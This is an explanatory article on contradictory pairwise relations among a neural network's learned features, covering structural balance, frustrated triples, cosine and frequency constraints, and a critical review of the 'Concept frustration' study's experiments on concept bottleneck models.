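# Internal consistency of learned representations: when relations among a neural network's features contradict each other

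## What it means for features to contradict each other

A neural network learns to represent properties of its input, such as whether a sentence is in French, whether a photograph shows a wheel, or whether one number exceeds another. Some of these properties tend to occur together, and others exclude each other. Inside the network, the representation of one property can strengthen or suppress the representation of another. The network may also rank the properties, or place some closer together than others. Researchers who study the internal consistency of learned representations ask whether all these pairwise relations can hold at once, and what follows for the network, or for the person studying it, when they cannot.

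### How a network represents a property

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and the list a layer produces for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. In a large language model, this list has thousands of numbers for every word or fragment of a word. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) write the mapping from input to activation as a function f that takes an input x to a vector a in r-dimensional space. Direction, length and angle have their ordinary meanings for activations because a list of r numbers is also a point in that space.

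A feature is a property that the network represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. The more strongly an input has the property, the further the input's activation lies along that direction. This is a working assumption, and a network may instead store some properties along a curve or across several dimensions. A concept is a property that people have named and labelled, such as "toxic" or "malignant". It may match one of the network's features, be spread over several of them or correspond to none.

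Analysts look for these directions in two main ways. One is to train a probe for a chosen concept. They gather inputs with and without the concept, record the activations, and fit a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts from the activation whether the concept is present. The fitted weights give a direction for the concept. A probe that predicts well on new inputs shows that the activation contains the information, but does not show whether later layers use it.

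A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. The version that Parisini and colleagues use multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a fixed offset and sets negative results to zero to get a list of feature strengths. It then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, each weighted by its strength. Training favours having only a few nonzero strengths at a time. The set of directions, called the dictionary, usually has many more than r members.

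The dictionary can exceed r because networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Only r directions can be at right angles to one another in r dimensions, so any further ones must overlap with the rest. Suppose a network stores three features in a plane as arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart, and reads each feature by projecting the activation onto its arrow. When only the first feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. These unwanted readings are called interference, and setting negative values to zero removes them. When two features are active together, their arrows sum to one pointing directly away from the third, and their own readings are only 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

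### One arrangement for all the pairs

The mathematician Ernst Specker described a simple version of this problem in 1960, in a parable that Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010) retell in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer*. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes, each with or without a gem inside, and orders every suitor to open two of them. Whichever two a suitor opens, one holds a gem and the other is empty. Boxes with fixed contents could produce this result for any one pair, but not for all three pairs, because at least two boxes match in each of the eight ways to fill them.

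Pairwise relations among features contradict each other when no single arrangement of the features satisfies every relation. What counts as an arrangement depends on the type of relation.

| Relation between two features | Single arrangement that must exist | A set of relations that has none |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or oppose | A split into two groups, with agreeing items together and opposing items apart | A agrees with B, B agrees with C, A opposes C |
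| Excite or inhibit | The same kind of split, so that all routes from one feature to another have the same overall sign | A excites C directly and inhibits C through B |
| Rank above or below | One score for each item | A above B, B above C, C above A |
| Imply or exclude | On-off patterns that obey every rule, with each feature on in at least one pattern | A implies B, B implies C, A excludes C |
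| Lie near or far | Points in a space of a stated kind | A to B is 1, B to C is 1, A to C is 3 |
| Have a given cosine or correlation | One set of vectors, or one set of data | 0.9 for A and B, 0.9 for B and C, 0 for A and C |
| Be active together with a given frequency | One joint distribution: every on-off pattern with its share of inputs | Three features, each on for 40% of inputs, no two ever on together |

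The row on distances includes the words "of a stated kind" because whether a set of distances is contradictory depends on the kind of space. For example, suppose three places lie 2 apart from each other and a fourth lies 1 from each of them. No flat space of any number of dimensions contains four such points, because the fourth would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs at once. But if distance is measured along streets, they could be the junction and far ends of three streets of length 1. A claim of inconsistency is therefore incomplete unless it names the standard being used.

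### The frustrated triple

Agreement and opposition are the relations that have been studied the longest. In 1946 the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people feel tension when their likes and dislikes don't fit together, such as when they dislike something a friend likes. Cartwright and Harary (1956) formalized this idea in *Structural Balance*, representing items as points and relations as lines marked +1 or −1. The sign of a closed loop is the product of the signs of its lines, and a network is balanced when all its loops are positive. Their structure theorem states that a network is balanced exactly when its points can be divided into two groups, one of them possibly empty, with every positive line inside a group and every negative line between the groups.

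A frustrated triple is a set of three items whose relations have signs that multiply to −1. It is the smallest failure of this kind among items with one relation per pair. Gérard Toulouse introduced the term "frustration" in 1977 in the physics of magnets. In the simplest magnetic models, a spin points up or down, and a coupling between two spins favours either the same direction or opposite ones. When three spins form a triangle and every coupling favours opposite directions, at least two spins must point the same way, so at least one coupling is unsatisfied. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) describes the correspondence between structural balance and frustration in magnets, as well as its limit. People can mend an unbalanced triangle by changing a friendship into a hostility, whereas the couplings of a standard spin model are fixed. A trained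 network whose weights no longer change is closer to the magnet, because any frustration in its weights remains.

Two sign patterns make a triple frustrated. In the first, A agrees with B and B agrees with C, but A opposes C. In the second, all three oppose each other. Only the first is still a contradiction if the items may form more than two groups, a looser standard that Vaccario and colleagues describe as weak balance. For example, the features "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" exclude each other, but a network can coherently learn them as three categories. Counting them as a conflict assumes that they should lie along a single for-and-against axis.

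Cartwright and Harary also separated the opposite of a relation from its absence. In their graphs, they draw a negative line for disliking someone and no line for merely not liking them. For directions, a cosine near −1 indicates opposition, while a cosine near 0 indicates no relation. An analyst who counts even tiny cosines as positive or negative links will find many frustrated triples. Four of the eight ways to assign signs to three links multiply to −1, so if the signs were random, about half of all triples would be frustrated.

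The same theory covers influence. Cartwright and Harary also proved that a network is balanced if and only if all paths between any two points have the same sign. If feature A raises feature C directly but also raises B, which lowers C, the two paths have opposite signs and the network is unbalanced. Engineers build such circuits on purpose, for example to damp a signal. The imbalance only means that we can't simply describe A as good or bad for C regardless of the path.

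Most networks of any size contain some negative loops, so knowing only whether a network is balanced gives little information. Aref (2019), in *Signed Network Structural Analysis and Applications with a Focus on Balance Theory*, compared several measures of partial balance and recommended the frustration index, the smallest number of links whose removal leaves a balanced network. A weighted version is the share of total link weight that the best two-way split still violates. For the three arrows at 120 degrees, every link has weight 0.5 and the best split violates one of the three links, so the index is one third.

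### What cosines and correlations allow

Those three arrows form a frustrated triple because their pairwise cosines are all −0.5, but they exist in a plane and a small network can make good use of them. Whether numbers are possible as cosines is therefore a separate question from whether their signs permit a two-way split.

For three directions with cosines a, b and c, the test is whether

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

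is zero or more. The expression equals the squared volume of the slanted box that the three unit arrows span, and a squared volume cannot be negative. With all three cosines at −0.5 it equals 1 − 0.25 − 0.75 = 0: the box is flat, because the arrows lie in a plane. With all three at −0.6 it equals 1 − 0.432 − 1.08 = −0.512, and no such arrows exist in a space of any dimension. Adding the arrows together leads to the same verdict. The squared length of the sum of three unit arrows is 3 plus twice the sum of their cosines, which for −0.6 gives 3 − 3.6 = −0.6.

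*Inequalities for generalized matrix function and inner product* (2020) states the rule in terms of the angles between three vectors. No angle exceeds the sum of the other two, and the three add up to at most 360 degrees. Three angles of 120 degrees reach that limit exactly. Three vectors therefore cannot all have pairwise cosines of −0.6, because each angle would be about 127 degrees and the total would be about 381.

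Two known cosines therefore limit the third. In *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, Schubert (2021) showed that if the known cosines are a and b, the third lies within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of their product, ab. If the cosine is 0.9 both between A and B and between B and C, the product is 0.81 and the margin is 0.19, so the cosine between A and C must be at least 0.62. Schubert argues that this bound can't be tightened because it comes directly from the angles.

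The bound also limits how strong the relations in a frustrated triple of real vectors can be. When a² + b² exceeds 1, the margin is smaller than the size of the product, so the third cosine must have the same sign as the product and the triple cannot be frustrated. If two cosines are 0.7, the third can be no lower than −0.02. Frustration among directions taken from one set of vectors therefore requires moderate cosines, and two strong relations in a triple rule it out.

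Correlations obey the same arithmetic, because the correlation between two features across a set of inputs is the cosine between their lists of values after subtracting each list's average. If two of the correlations among three features are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. A third correlation of 0 would make the test expression 1 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.62, and no joint distribution can make it negative.

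A larger set can be inconsistent even if every triple in it passes the test. For example, three directions can all have pairwise cosines of −0.4, since the squared length of the sum of their unit vectors is then 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, but with four directions it would be 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, which is impossible. For signs alone, Vaccario and colleagues note that a signed network with a link between every two items is balanced if all its triples are. If some links are missing, a longer loop can contain a conflict even if every triple is balanced. Cartwright and Harary give an example in which all the loops of three are positive and a loop of four is negative.

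Software often reports a "cosine distance", defined as 1 minus the cosine. Schubert points out that this quantity does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For three arrows in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two 45-degree steps have cosine distances of about 0.29 each, which add up to less than the direct distance of 1. An analyst who assumed that cosine distance obeys the rule would report a contradiction, even though the three arrows can exist together. The angle itself obeys the rule, and so does the straight-line distance between the tips of unit-length arrows, √(2 − 2 × cosine).

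### What frequencies allow

Analysts working with sparse autoencoders and labelled datasets often use a cruder relation, namely how often two features are active on the same input. Suppose three features are each active on 40% of inputs and no two are ever active together. Any two of them can meet these conditions, since together they cover 80% of inputs, but all three cannot, since they would have to cover 120%.

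In the nineteenth century, George Boole asked which numerical constraints the frequencies of events must obey, given the logical relations between the events. He called these constraints "conditions of possible experience". *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (Abramsky, 2020) explains a direct way to obtain them, which Abramsky developed with Lucien Hardy. If at most *k* statements in a list can be true together, their probabilities cannot add up to more than *k*.

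The example contains six statements: A is on, B is on, C is on, and, for each of the three pairs, the two features are not both on. At most four of these can be true together. If one feature is on, its statement and all three exclusions are true. If two are on, both of their statements are true and one exclusion is false. The measured probabilities of the six statements add up to 3 × 0.4 + 3 × 1 = 4.2. This exceeds the maximum of 4 by 0.2, which corresponds to the extra 20% of inputs the three features would need if no two were ever on together.

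The frequencies of some pairs can also force another pair to overlap. If A is active on 40% of inputs, A and B are active together on 30% of all inputs, and A and C are active together on 30%, then B and C must be active together on at least 20%, because both 30% shares have to fit within A's 40%. For three on-off features, a short list of such inequalities determines whether a given table of single and pairwise frequencies is possible. *Compatibility of subsystem states* credits this result to Itamar Pitowsky, who studied these problems in connection with quantum mechanics. Abramsky reports that Pitowsky proved the problem NP-complete for many features, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The number of on-off patterns doubles with each added feature, from 8 for three features to more than a million for twenty.

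Correlations among on-off features are also more tightly constrained than cosines among vectors. Suppose three features are each on for half of all inputs, with a value of +1 when on and −1 when off. In each of the eight possible patterns, the three pairwise products sum to 3 or −1, so their averages, which are the features' correlations, cannot sum to less than −1. *Possible Experience* (Hess, Michielsen and De Raedt, 2009) traces this inequality to Boole. Three correlations of −0.4 are impossible for such features because they sum to −1.2. Three vectors can have pairwise cosines of −0.4, since the test expression comes to 0.39. An analyst who converts graded activations into on-off labels for some pairs but not others can therefore find a contradiction that isn't there or miss a real one.

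### What a conflict requires

The squared length of a weighted sum of unit vectors depends only on the weights and the vectors' pairwise cosines, and it is never negative. A table of cosines is possible exactly when this quantity is zero or more for every choice of positive or negative weights. Cosines computed from one set of vectors therefore always meet this condition, whatever the network has learned. Correlations computed on one set of inputs meet it for the same reason, and frequencies counted on one set of inputs always fit a joint distribution, the one observed in those inputs. Arithmetic guarantees these results, so they are not evidence that a network is coherent.

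One way to find a conflict is to hold the relations among features to a stricter standard than whether they are possible. The two-way split requires agreement and opposition to line up along one axis, although vectors in two or more dimensions need not do so. This stricter standard needs its own justification. A researcher has reason to expect two groups when studying whether a model keeps "honest" and "deceptive" apart, but not when studying days of the week.

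When pairs of features are measured on different data, arithmetic no longer guarantees that their correlations are consistent. Suppose an analyst fits a probe for "bank" on financial news and finds a correlation of 0.9 with a feature for money, then measures "bank" on travel writing and finds a correlation of 0.9 with a feature for rivers. On a third collection of texts, the features for money and rivers have a correlation of 0. Each correlation may be correct, but no joint distribution has all three, probably because "bank" stood for different properties in the first two measurements. Abramsky describes such data as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent". His formal definition also requires measurements that share an item to agree about that item on its own, and analysts of networks can check this first. If "bank" is active on 5% of inputs in one collection and 30% in the other,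 the inputs already differ, and a failure to fit all three pairs together is weak evidence about the network.

Hess and colleagues construct a case that passes the preliminary check but still produces the contradiction. Doctors in Lille and Lyon record whether patients born in Africa, Asia and Europe show a symptom, and label each patient only by birthplace. On even dates, African-born patients have the symptom in both cities, European-born patients have it in neither, and Asian-born patients have it in Lille but not in Lyon. On odd dates, all these results reverse, so each group shows the symptom half the time. On any date, an African-born patient in Lille differs from both an Asian-born and a European-born patient in Lyon, and an Asian-born patient in Lille differs from a European-born patient in Lyon. The three averages sum to −3, below the limit of −1, as with Specker's boxes. If the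 doctors add the city to the label, "Asian-born in Lille" and "Asian-born in Lyon" become separate items, so the three comparisons no longer form a loop and the contradiction disappears.

A third source of conflict is relations that depend on what the network does with its vectors. Suppose a network compares two features by rotating the second arrow 90 degrees clockwise and projecting the first onto the result, which a single weight matrix can do. For the same arrows as before, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the cosines are still consistent, but the first arrow now ranks above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, each by 0.87. Giving each feature a score cannot reproduce these comparisons, because differences between scores always sum to zero around a loop, and these sum to 2.6.

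Parisini and colleagues apply the frustrated triple to concepts, weighting directions by their influence on a prediction. The weighting can change which pairs agree and which oppose, but the results still behave as cosines, so it cannot produce an impossible set of values and can only reveal conflicts among their signs.

### Three places where a conflict can lie

A conflict may lie in the stored features, when the activations encode relations that cannot all be true at once. For example, the encoded distances between towns may not fit on any map, or the network may encode the same property in incompatible ways in different contexts. Better measurement would confirm the conflict, but removing it would require changing the network.

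The contradiction may instead lie in how the network uses its features. Later layers can combine coherent features in an incoherent way, as the quarter-turn does with three ordinary arrows, so that the network's answers contradict each other even though its activations do not. Researchers disagree about where the contradiction lies in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that was trained on Manhattan taxi rides. The street map reconstructed from its outputs is impossible, but this does not settle whether its internal map is impossible too.

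The network may also be coherent, and the fault may lie in the analyst's list of concepts. The doctors' list left out the city, and the list with "bank" on it used one name for two things. This is a concrete risk for a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a fixed list of concepts named by experts and then bases its answer on those predictions alone. Parisini and colleagues use the term "concept frustration" for a contradiction among listed concepts that is caused by an unlisted one. Adding concepts to the list or dividing them more finely fixes the problem, whereas retraining the network to remove the contradiction would damage something that was working.

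An analyst can seldom locate the source of a contradiction from the correlations alone. Correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 could arise because the network stores "bank" differently in financial and travel texts, or because one label covers two features. If the analyst measured correlations in the network's outputs, they could also arise because later layers treat one stored feature differently in the two settings. To tell these causes apart, the analyst has to split the label and measure again, take all three correlations on the same texts, or alter the stored feature and check whether the outputs change with it.

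## Testing whether concepts agree or oppose

An analyst looking for frustrated triples in a trained network needs to measure whether two concepts agree or oppose inside it. In *Concept frustration*, published in March 2026, Parisini and colleagues measure this by how the concepts affect a classifier's prediction. They also take a direction that a model found without labels as evidence of a concept missing from an expert's list if the direction forms a frustrated triple with two concepts on the list. This diagnosis could be wrong even if the measurement is sound, so each needs its own check.

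### Three models trained on the same activations

The procedure starts with activations from an existing network, such as a language model's representation of a headline. Each input has a yes-or-no task label and expert labels for a few concepts. The analyst trains three small models on this data.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020) built a concept bottleneck model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. It predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then computes the grade from those predictions alone. If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur, they can correct that value, and the model recomputes the grade.

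The two halves of such a model can be trained separately or jointly. Joint training minimizes the task error plus a constant times the concept error, so the model's concepts can depart from their labels when that improves the final answer. When Koh and colleagues applied the method to photographs of 200 bird species, the jointly trained model had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for separate training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. They attribute the improvement over separate training to the model's ability to modify the concepts.

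Parisini and colleagues train both halves of the model jointly and keep them linear. The model multiplies the activation a by a matrix Q, which has one row per concept, and then converts a weighted sum of the results into a probability. Each row of Q is a direction in activation space that serves as the model's version of one concept.

The sparse autoencoder supplies candidate directions for features that nobody labelled. Its dictionary has 60 directions in the simplest simulation and 300 in the experiments on real data. The remaining model, a black-box classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units, predicts the task label from the whole activation without using any concepts. It is used to show which directions matter for the task.

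### From gradients to a frustration score

Let p(a) be the probability that the black box assigns to "yes" for activation a, and let g(a) be the gradient of the corresponding log-odds, the direction in which a small step raises them fastest. The Fisher metric at that input is the matrix

F(a) = p(a)(1 − p(a)) g(a)g(a)ᵀ.

It measures how much a small step changes the prediction. For two directions u and v, the quantity uᵀFv equals p(1 − p) times the effect of a step along u times the effect of a step along v. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so inputs that the classifier finds hard count more. Parisini and colleagues average F over the inputs for which p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, close to the decision boundary. With the averaged matrix F̄, the task-aligned similarity of two directions is

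s(u, v) = uᵀF̄v / √(uᵀF̄u × vᵀF̄v).

If F̄ is replaced by the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine, which Parisini and colleagues use as a "Euclidean" comparison.

The scores use these similarities to detect frustrated triples of two listed concepts and one dictionary direction. The pairwise score uses the dictionary direction that frustrates each pair of concepts most. A global score, γ, summarizes the pairs.

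The averaging is essential, because at a single input no triple can be frustrated. The matrix g(a)g(a)ᵀ has rank one, meaning that it registers movement along g and ignores all movement at right angles to it. The similarity of u and v at that input therefore reduces to

(u·g)(v·g) / (|u·g| |v·g|),

which is +1 if both directions push the prediction the same way and −1 if they push it opposite ways. (It is undefined if one of them has no effect.) Each direction simply gets a sign, and in a triple each sign appears in two of the three similarities, so the product is always +1.

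The averaged score must therefore reflect how the gradient varies between inputs. This is easier to see with an equivalent calculation, in which each direction has a list of its effects on the prediction at every input near the boundary, weighted by √(p(1 − p)). The similarity of two directions is the cosine between their lists. If each direction always pushed the prediction the same way, every list would have a single sign and no triple could be frustrated. So in a frustrated triple, at least one direction must raise the predicted probability for some inputs and lower it for others. For example, positive wording might make a headline about a disaster look more sarcastic and a headline about a wedding look less so.

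A purely linear black box has the same gradient direction everywhere, so its frustration score is zero however the concepts are correlated. Parisini and colleagues list their use of a simple black box as a limitation and note that a more complex predictive model may induce a richer geometry. Because the score depends on the classifier, two equally accurate black boxes can also give different scores on the same concepts if one has a more curved decision boundary.

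### A treasure hunter on a flat or round world

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the idea with buried treasure. The listed concepts are the treasure's distances from the North and South Poles, measured parallel to the surface at the treasure's own depth. Depth is not listed. If the world is a flat disk with ground beneath it, digging down changes neither distance. On a ball, each deeper layer is a smaller sphere, so digging down shortens both. Someone who thinks the world is flat cannot explain how both distances can shrink at once, since at any fixed depth on the ball, moving away from one pole means moving equally far towards the other. The two distances oppose each other and depth opposes both, and these three negative relations make the triple frustrated.

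For each world they generated 8,000 treasure locations, turned the two distances and the depth into 64-number activations with a random linear map plus noise, and trained the models to predict whether a treasure lay within 0.75 of a fixed point on the equator. They repeated this 50 times. The task-aligned score averaged 0.198 on the ball and 0.126 on the flat world, and a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences by size, gave p = 0.0059. The Euclidean score was 0.045 on the ball and 0.049 on the flat world, with p = 0.118.

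Parisini and colleagues chose the probability range 0.2 to 0.8 in this same experiment, by trying five ranges and keeping the one that separated the two worlds most strongly. The ball had the higher score with all five, so the direction of the result does not depend on the choice of range, but the p-value is the lowest of five. Multiplying it by five, the usual conservative correction, gives 0.03.

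The Euclidean score is also a weak baseline in this simulation. The random map assigns each concept its own random direction in 64 dimensions. However strongly the concepts correlate, these directions are nearly at right angles, with cosines typically about 0.125 in size, so ordinary cosines could hardly reveal a relation among the concepts. A fairer comparison would use the correlations between the concepts' readings across inputs, which need no black box.

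The rules for placing the treasure are simple enough that these correlations can be calculated exactly. Across the ball as a whole, each distance has a correlation of −0.75 with depth, but the two distances have a correlation of +0.14 with each other, because treasures near the centre are close to both poles. The product of the three correlations is positive, so the triple is not frustrated in the data as a whole. The distances oppose each other only among treasures at the same depth. An exact linear equation relates the two distances and the depth, so +0.14 is the lowest correlation between the distances that two correlations of −0.75 allow. The higher score on the ball must therefore come from the way the classifier's curved boundary responds to the concepts, rather than from frustrated correlations in the simulated data.

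The conflict did not hurt the concept bottleneck model in this example either. Its accuracy was 0.824 on the ball and 0.811 on the flat world, and its errors on the two distances did not differ detectably.

### What frustration does to the best possible accuracy

Parisini and colleagues also derive how well any classifier can do when it knows only the listed concepts. They assume that all concepts follow a joint Gaussian distribution and that the label depends on whether a weighted sum of the concepts, plus noise, is positive. The task weights are ψₖ for the known concepts and ψᵤ for the unknown ones. Bₖₖ is the covariance matrix of the known concepts, and Bₖᵤ contains the covariances between known and unknown concepts.

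The derivation has three steps. The known concepts partly predict the unknown ones, so the best estimate of the weighted sum gives the known concepts adjusted weights,

φ = ψₖ + Bₖₖ⁻¹Bₖᵤψᵤ.

This estimate has variance S = φᵀBₖₖφ. What it leaves unexplained is the part of the unknown concepts that the known ones cannot predict, plus the noise; call its variance N. The best classifier answers "yes" when the estimate is positive, and it is right whenever the estimate and the true sum have the same sign. For Gaussian variables this happens with probability

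accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S/N).

S is the sum T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃. T₁ = ψₖᵀBₖₖψₖ is the signal from the known concepts alone. T₂ = ψₖᵀBₖᵤψᵤ is positive when the known concepts' link to the unknown ones reinforces their own effect on the label, and negative when it opposes that effect. T₃ = ψᵤᵀBᵤₖBₖₖ⁻¹Bₖᵤψᵤ, where Bᵤₖ is the transpose of Bₖᵤ, is never negative and measures how much of the unknown signal can be recovered from the known concepts.

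Two known concepts and one unknown concept are enough to test how frustration affects this formula. Suppose the known concepts each have variance 1 and their covariance is −0.5, all three task weights are 1, and N = 1. Only the covariance of each known concept with the unknown one changes.

| Covariances with the unknown concept | Frustrated? | T₁ | 2T₂ | T₃ | S | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
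| 0 and 0 | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | Yes | 1 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 0.82 |
| −0.3 and −0.3 | Yes | 1 | −1.2 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 and −0.3 | No | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.76 |

Frustrated triples have both the highest and the lowest accuracy in the table. When the unknown concept rises with both known concepts and also favours "yes", the known concepts act as a proxy for it, which improves accuracy. When it falls as they rise, its effect on the label cancels much of theirs. The product of the three signs is the same in both cases, because reversing both links to the unknown concept leaves it unchanged. Frustration alone therefore does not determine whether a missing concept lowers accuracy, which depends on how that concept relates to the task.

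The theorem is sound under its assumptions, though Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that real representations may have more complex associations than a linear-Gaussian model allows. Their claim that frustration acts mainly by changing T₂ is harder to defend, given the table above and their own simulations.

### The 600 synthetic datasets

Parisini and colleagues simulated datasets with 50 concepts each and gave the bottleneck model 10, 20, 30 or 40 of them. In two of the three settings, they linked each omitted concept to a chosen pair of included ones. The signs of these links conflict with the pair's covariance in the "frustrated" setting and fit it in the "consistent" setting. The "independent" setting has no links. Each setting had 200 datasets, one for each combination of the four numbers of included concepts, five levels of dependence on the omitted concepts and ten random seeds.

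| Average over 200 datasets | Independent | Consistent | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box accuracy | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Bottleneck model accuracy | 0.783 | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| Squared error on concepts | 2.1 | 40.9 | 63.7 |
| Task-aligned score γ | 0.0160 | 0.0276 | 0.0367 |
| Euclidean score γ | 0.0076 | 0.0074 | 0.0080 |

The frustrated setting has the lowest bottleneck accuracy and the highest task-aligned score, and both differ from their values in the consistent setting (p < 0.0001). The black-box model does equally well in the two settings, so the task itself is no harder. Parisini and colleagues conclude that frustration limits bottleneck models and that the task-aligned score detects it.

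The consistent setting, in the middle column, complicates that conclusion. It contains no planted frustration, yet it accounts for 0.065 of the 0.084 drop in accuracy and more than half of the rise in the score. Most of the accuracy loss and much of the score increase therefore accompany any link between known and unknown concepts. An analyst who saw a score of 0.028 in a real network could not tell whether the missing concept contradicted the listed ones or supported them.

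The accuracy theorem does not explain the drop either. Its formula depends on T₁, T₂, T₃ and N. For each setting, Parisini and colleagues report the first three terms and the part of N that comes from the unknown concepts. T₁ and N are the same in all three settings by design. T₂ does not differ detectably between the frustrated and consistent settings (p = 0.74), but T₃ is typically larger in the frustrated setting (median paired difference 615). The best possible accuracy with the known concepts should therefore typically be higher under frustration than under consistency, and lowest when the concepts are independent. The trained models show the opposite order, so their lost accuracy must come from training rather than from the limit the theorem describes.

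One likely cause is how the data are generated. To keep N constant, the generator adds variance to the unknown concepts whenever it links them to known ones, and it adds more when the links are frustrated. For two known concepts with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 in size, the added variance is 1 in the frustrated setting and one third in the consistent one. With many known concepts, the added variance can be very large. T₃ averages 327,000 in the frustrated setting and 2.8 million in the consistent one, compared with 251 for T₁. A few extreme datasets evidently dominate these averages, since the typical paired difference has the opposite sign. The settings therefore differ in both the scale of the activations and the pattern of signs, and large signals from the unknown concepts could by themselves make the concepts harder to learn. Rescaling the unknown concepts to equal variance in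 all three settings would separate the two explanations.

In these simulations, both the activations and the weighted sum behind the label are linear in the concepts, so the best classifier on the activations has a flat decision boundary. An ideal black box would therefore have one gradient direction and a frustration score of exactly zero in all three settings. The scores in the table measure how far the trained black box departs from that ideal. The departure evidently varies with the setting, perhaps because the scale of the data does, but this variation doesn't show that the planted conflict can be detected from a well-trained classifier.

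### Sarcastic headlines, gulls and terns

Parisini and colleagues used real data to test whether the score falls when the missing concept is added to the list. For the language task, they took 28,000 news headlines, about 13,000 of them labelled sarcastic, and computed activations with the language model DeBERTa. They listed positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and omitted the intensity of sentiment, which rises with both.

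The vision task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, using activations from the image model CLIP. The list contained "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", which tend to occur together in these birds. It left out "solid wing pattern", which tends to occur with white upperparts but without the gull-like shape. The labels came from the bird dataset used by Koh and colleagues, who considered its attribute labels noisy enough to replace each one with the majority label for the species, so correlations computed from individual photographs deserve some caution.

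For each task, Parisini and colleagues trained one bottleneck model on the two listed concepts and another on all three. They compared the two shared concepts' pairwise score between the models, using the same sparse autoencoder dictionary for both. They used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and training ten times, each time holding out a different part for testing.

| | Sarcasm, two concepts | Sarcasm, three | Birds, two concepts | Birds, three |
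|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned score | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy | 0.728 | 0.805 | 0.639 | 0.755 |

The task-aligned score fell in both tasks (p = 0.0488 for each). The Euclidean score did not change detectably in either. The accuracy gains had p-values of 0.058 and 0.097.

Both tasks produced the same p-value because, with ten pairs, the Wilcoxon test can return only certain values, and 0.0488 is the largest one below 0.05. When the ten differences are ranked from 1 to 10 by size, the ranks of those that go against the hypothesis add up to 8, out of a total of 55. If they had added up to 9, the p-value would have been 0.064, so both results passed the conventional threshold by the smallest possible margin. The sarcasm result also depends on a few folds, since the two averages differ by 0.039 but the median difference is only 0.003.

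The test assumes that the ten pairs are independent, but the folds are not. Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their examples, so a quirk of the data can push most folds the same way. Ten-fold cross-validation on one dataset therefore gives less information than ten datasets would, and the true p-values are probably above 0.05. Agreement between two unrelated tasks supports the result, but repeated training on fresh samples would be more convincing. No independent replication appears to have been published as of October 2026.

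Parisini and colleagues note that the pairwise score depends on choosing the most frustrating direction in the dictionary, and that other choices may give complementary information. The maximum over 300 directions tends to be positive by chance and to vary widely between runs. This makes the score's absolute size hard to interpret, but chance selection doesn't necessarily favour either bottleneck model by itself, since both were scored with the same dictionary.

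### A missing concept or a distorted one

Even a real fall in the score would not show that adding the third concept resolved a contradiction. The correlations among positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity are the same whether or not intensity is on the list, and the three concepts still form a frustrated triple after it is added. Like the three arrows at 120 degrees, these correlations can all hold at once, but they don't fit a single for-and-against axis.

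The direction that the model assigned to each of the two shared concepts changed, and the training method explains how that could happen. In a linear model, each row of Q depends only on its own concept's labels unless the task error also influences it. If Parisini and colleagues had trained the concept half separately, the rows for positive and negative sentiment would have been the same in both models, apart from random variation in training. So would the score, because the black box and the dictionary were also the same. The whole change in the score therefore comes from joint training, which shifts the directions of the listed concepts towards the task.

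Leakage is a common distortion in which a learned concept carries information that its label does not contain. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the biopsy concepts, so the model may encode that information in its value for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

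One study measured leakage by comparing how much information a learned concept has about the task label with how much the true concept has. When concepts were removed from five datasets and models were trained at three strengths of concept supervision, leakage increased in 14 of the 15 cases. The removed concept doesn't have to frustrate the others for this to happen, because joint training pushes a model to distort its remaining concepts whenever a concept that helps with the task is missing.

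This suggests another explanation for the headline and bird results. Omitting a useful third concept may have made the two listed concepts absorb some of its information, which changed their directions and raised the score. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by adding a different third concept that predicts the label equally well but agrees with the listed pair. If the score fell just as much, frustration would explain little of the original result. Neither real-data experiment includes this control, and the score's rise in the consistent synthetic setting gives some reason to expect such a fall.

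An analyst who only wants to know whether a list of concepts is complete can use a simpler test from the leakage study. Parisini and colleagues recommend training classifiers directly on the true concept labels, starting with a linear one and moving to more flexible ones. If even the flexible classifiers fall short of the required accuracy, the list is generally incomplete. In their five datasets, classifiers given the full list were right at least 99.9% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 66% and 84% when concepts were removed. The test needs no sparse autoencoder or Fisher metric, and it detects missing concepts whether or not they contradict the listed ones.

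Unlike this test, the frustration score could still offer a clue to what is missing. The dictionary direction that frustrates a pair most is a candidate for the missing concept, and an expert could try to name it from the inputs that activate it. The experiments so far do not establish that this works, because Parisini and colleagues chose sentiment intensity and wing pattern in advance rather than finding them in the dictionary.

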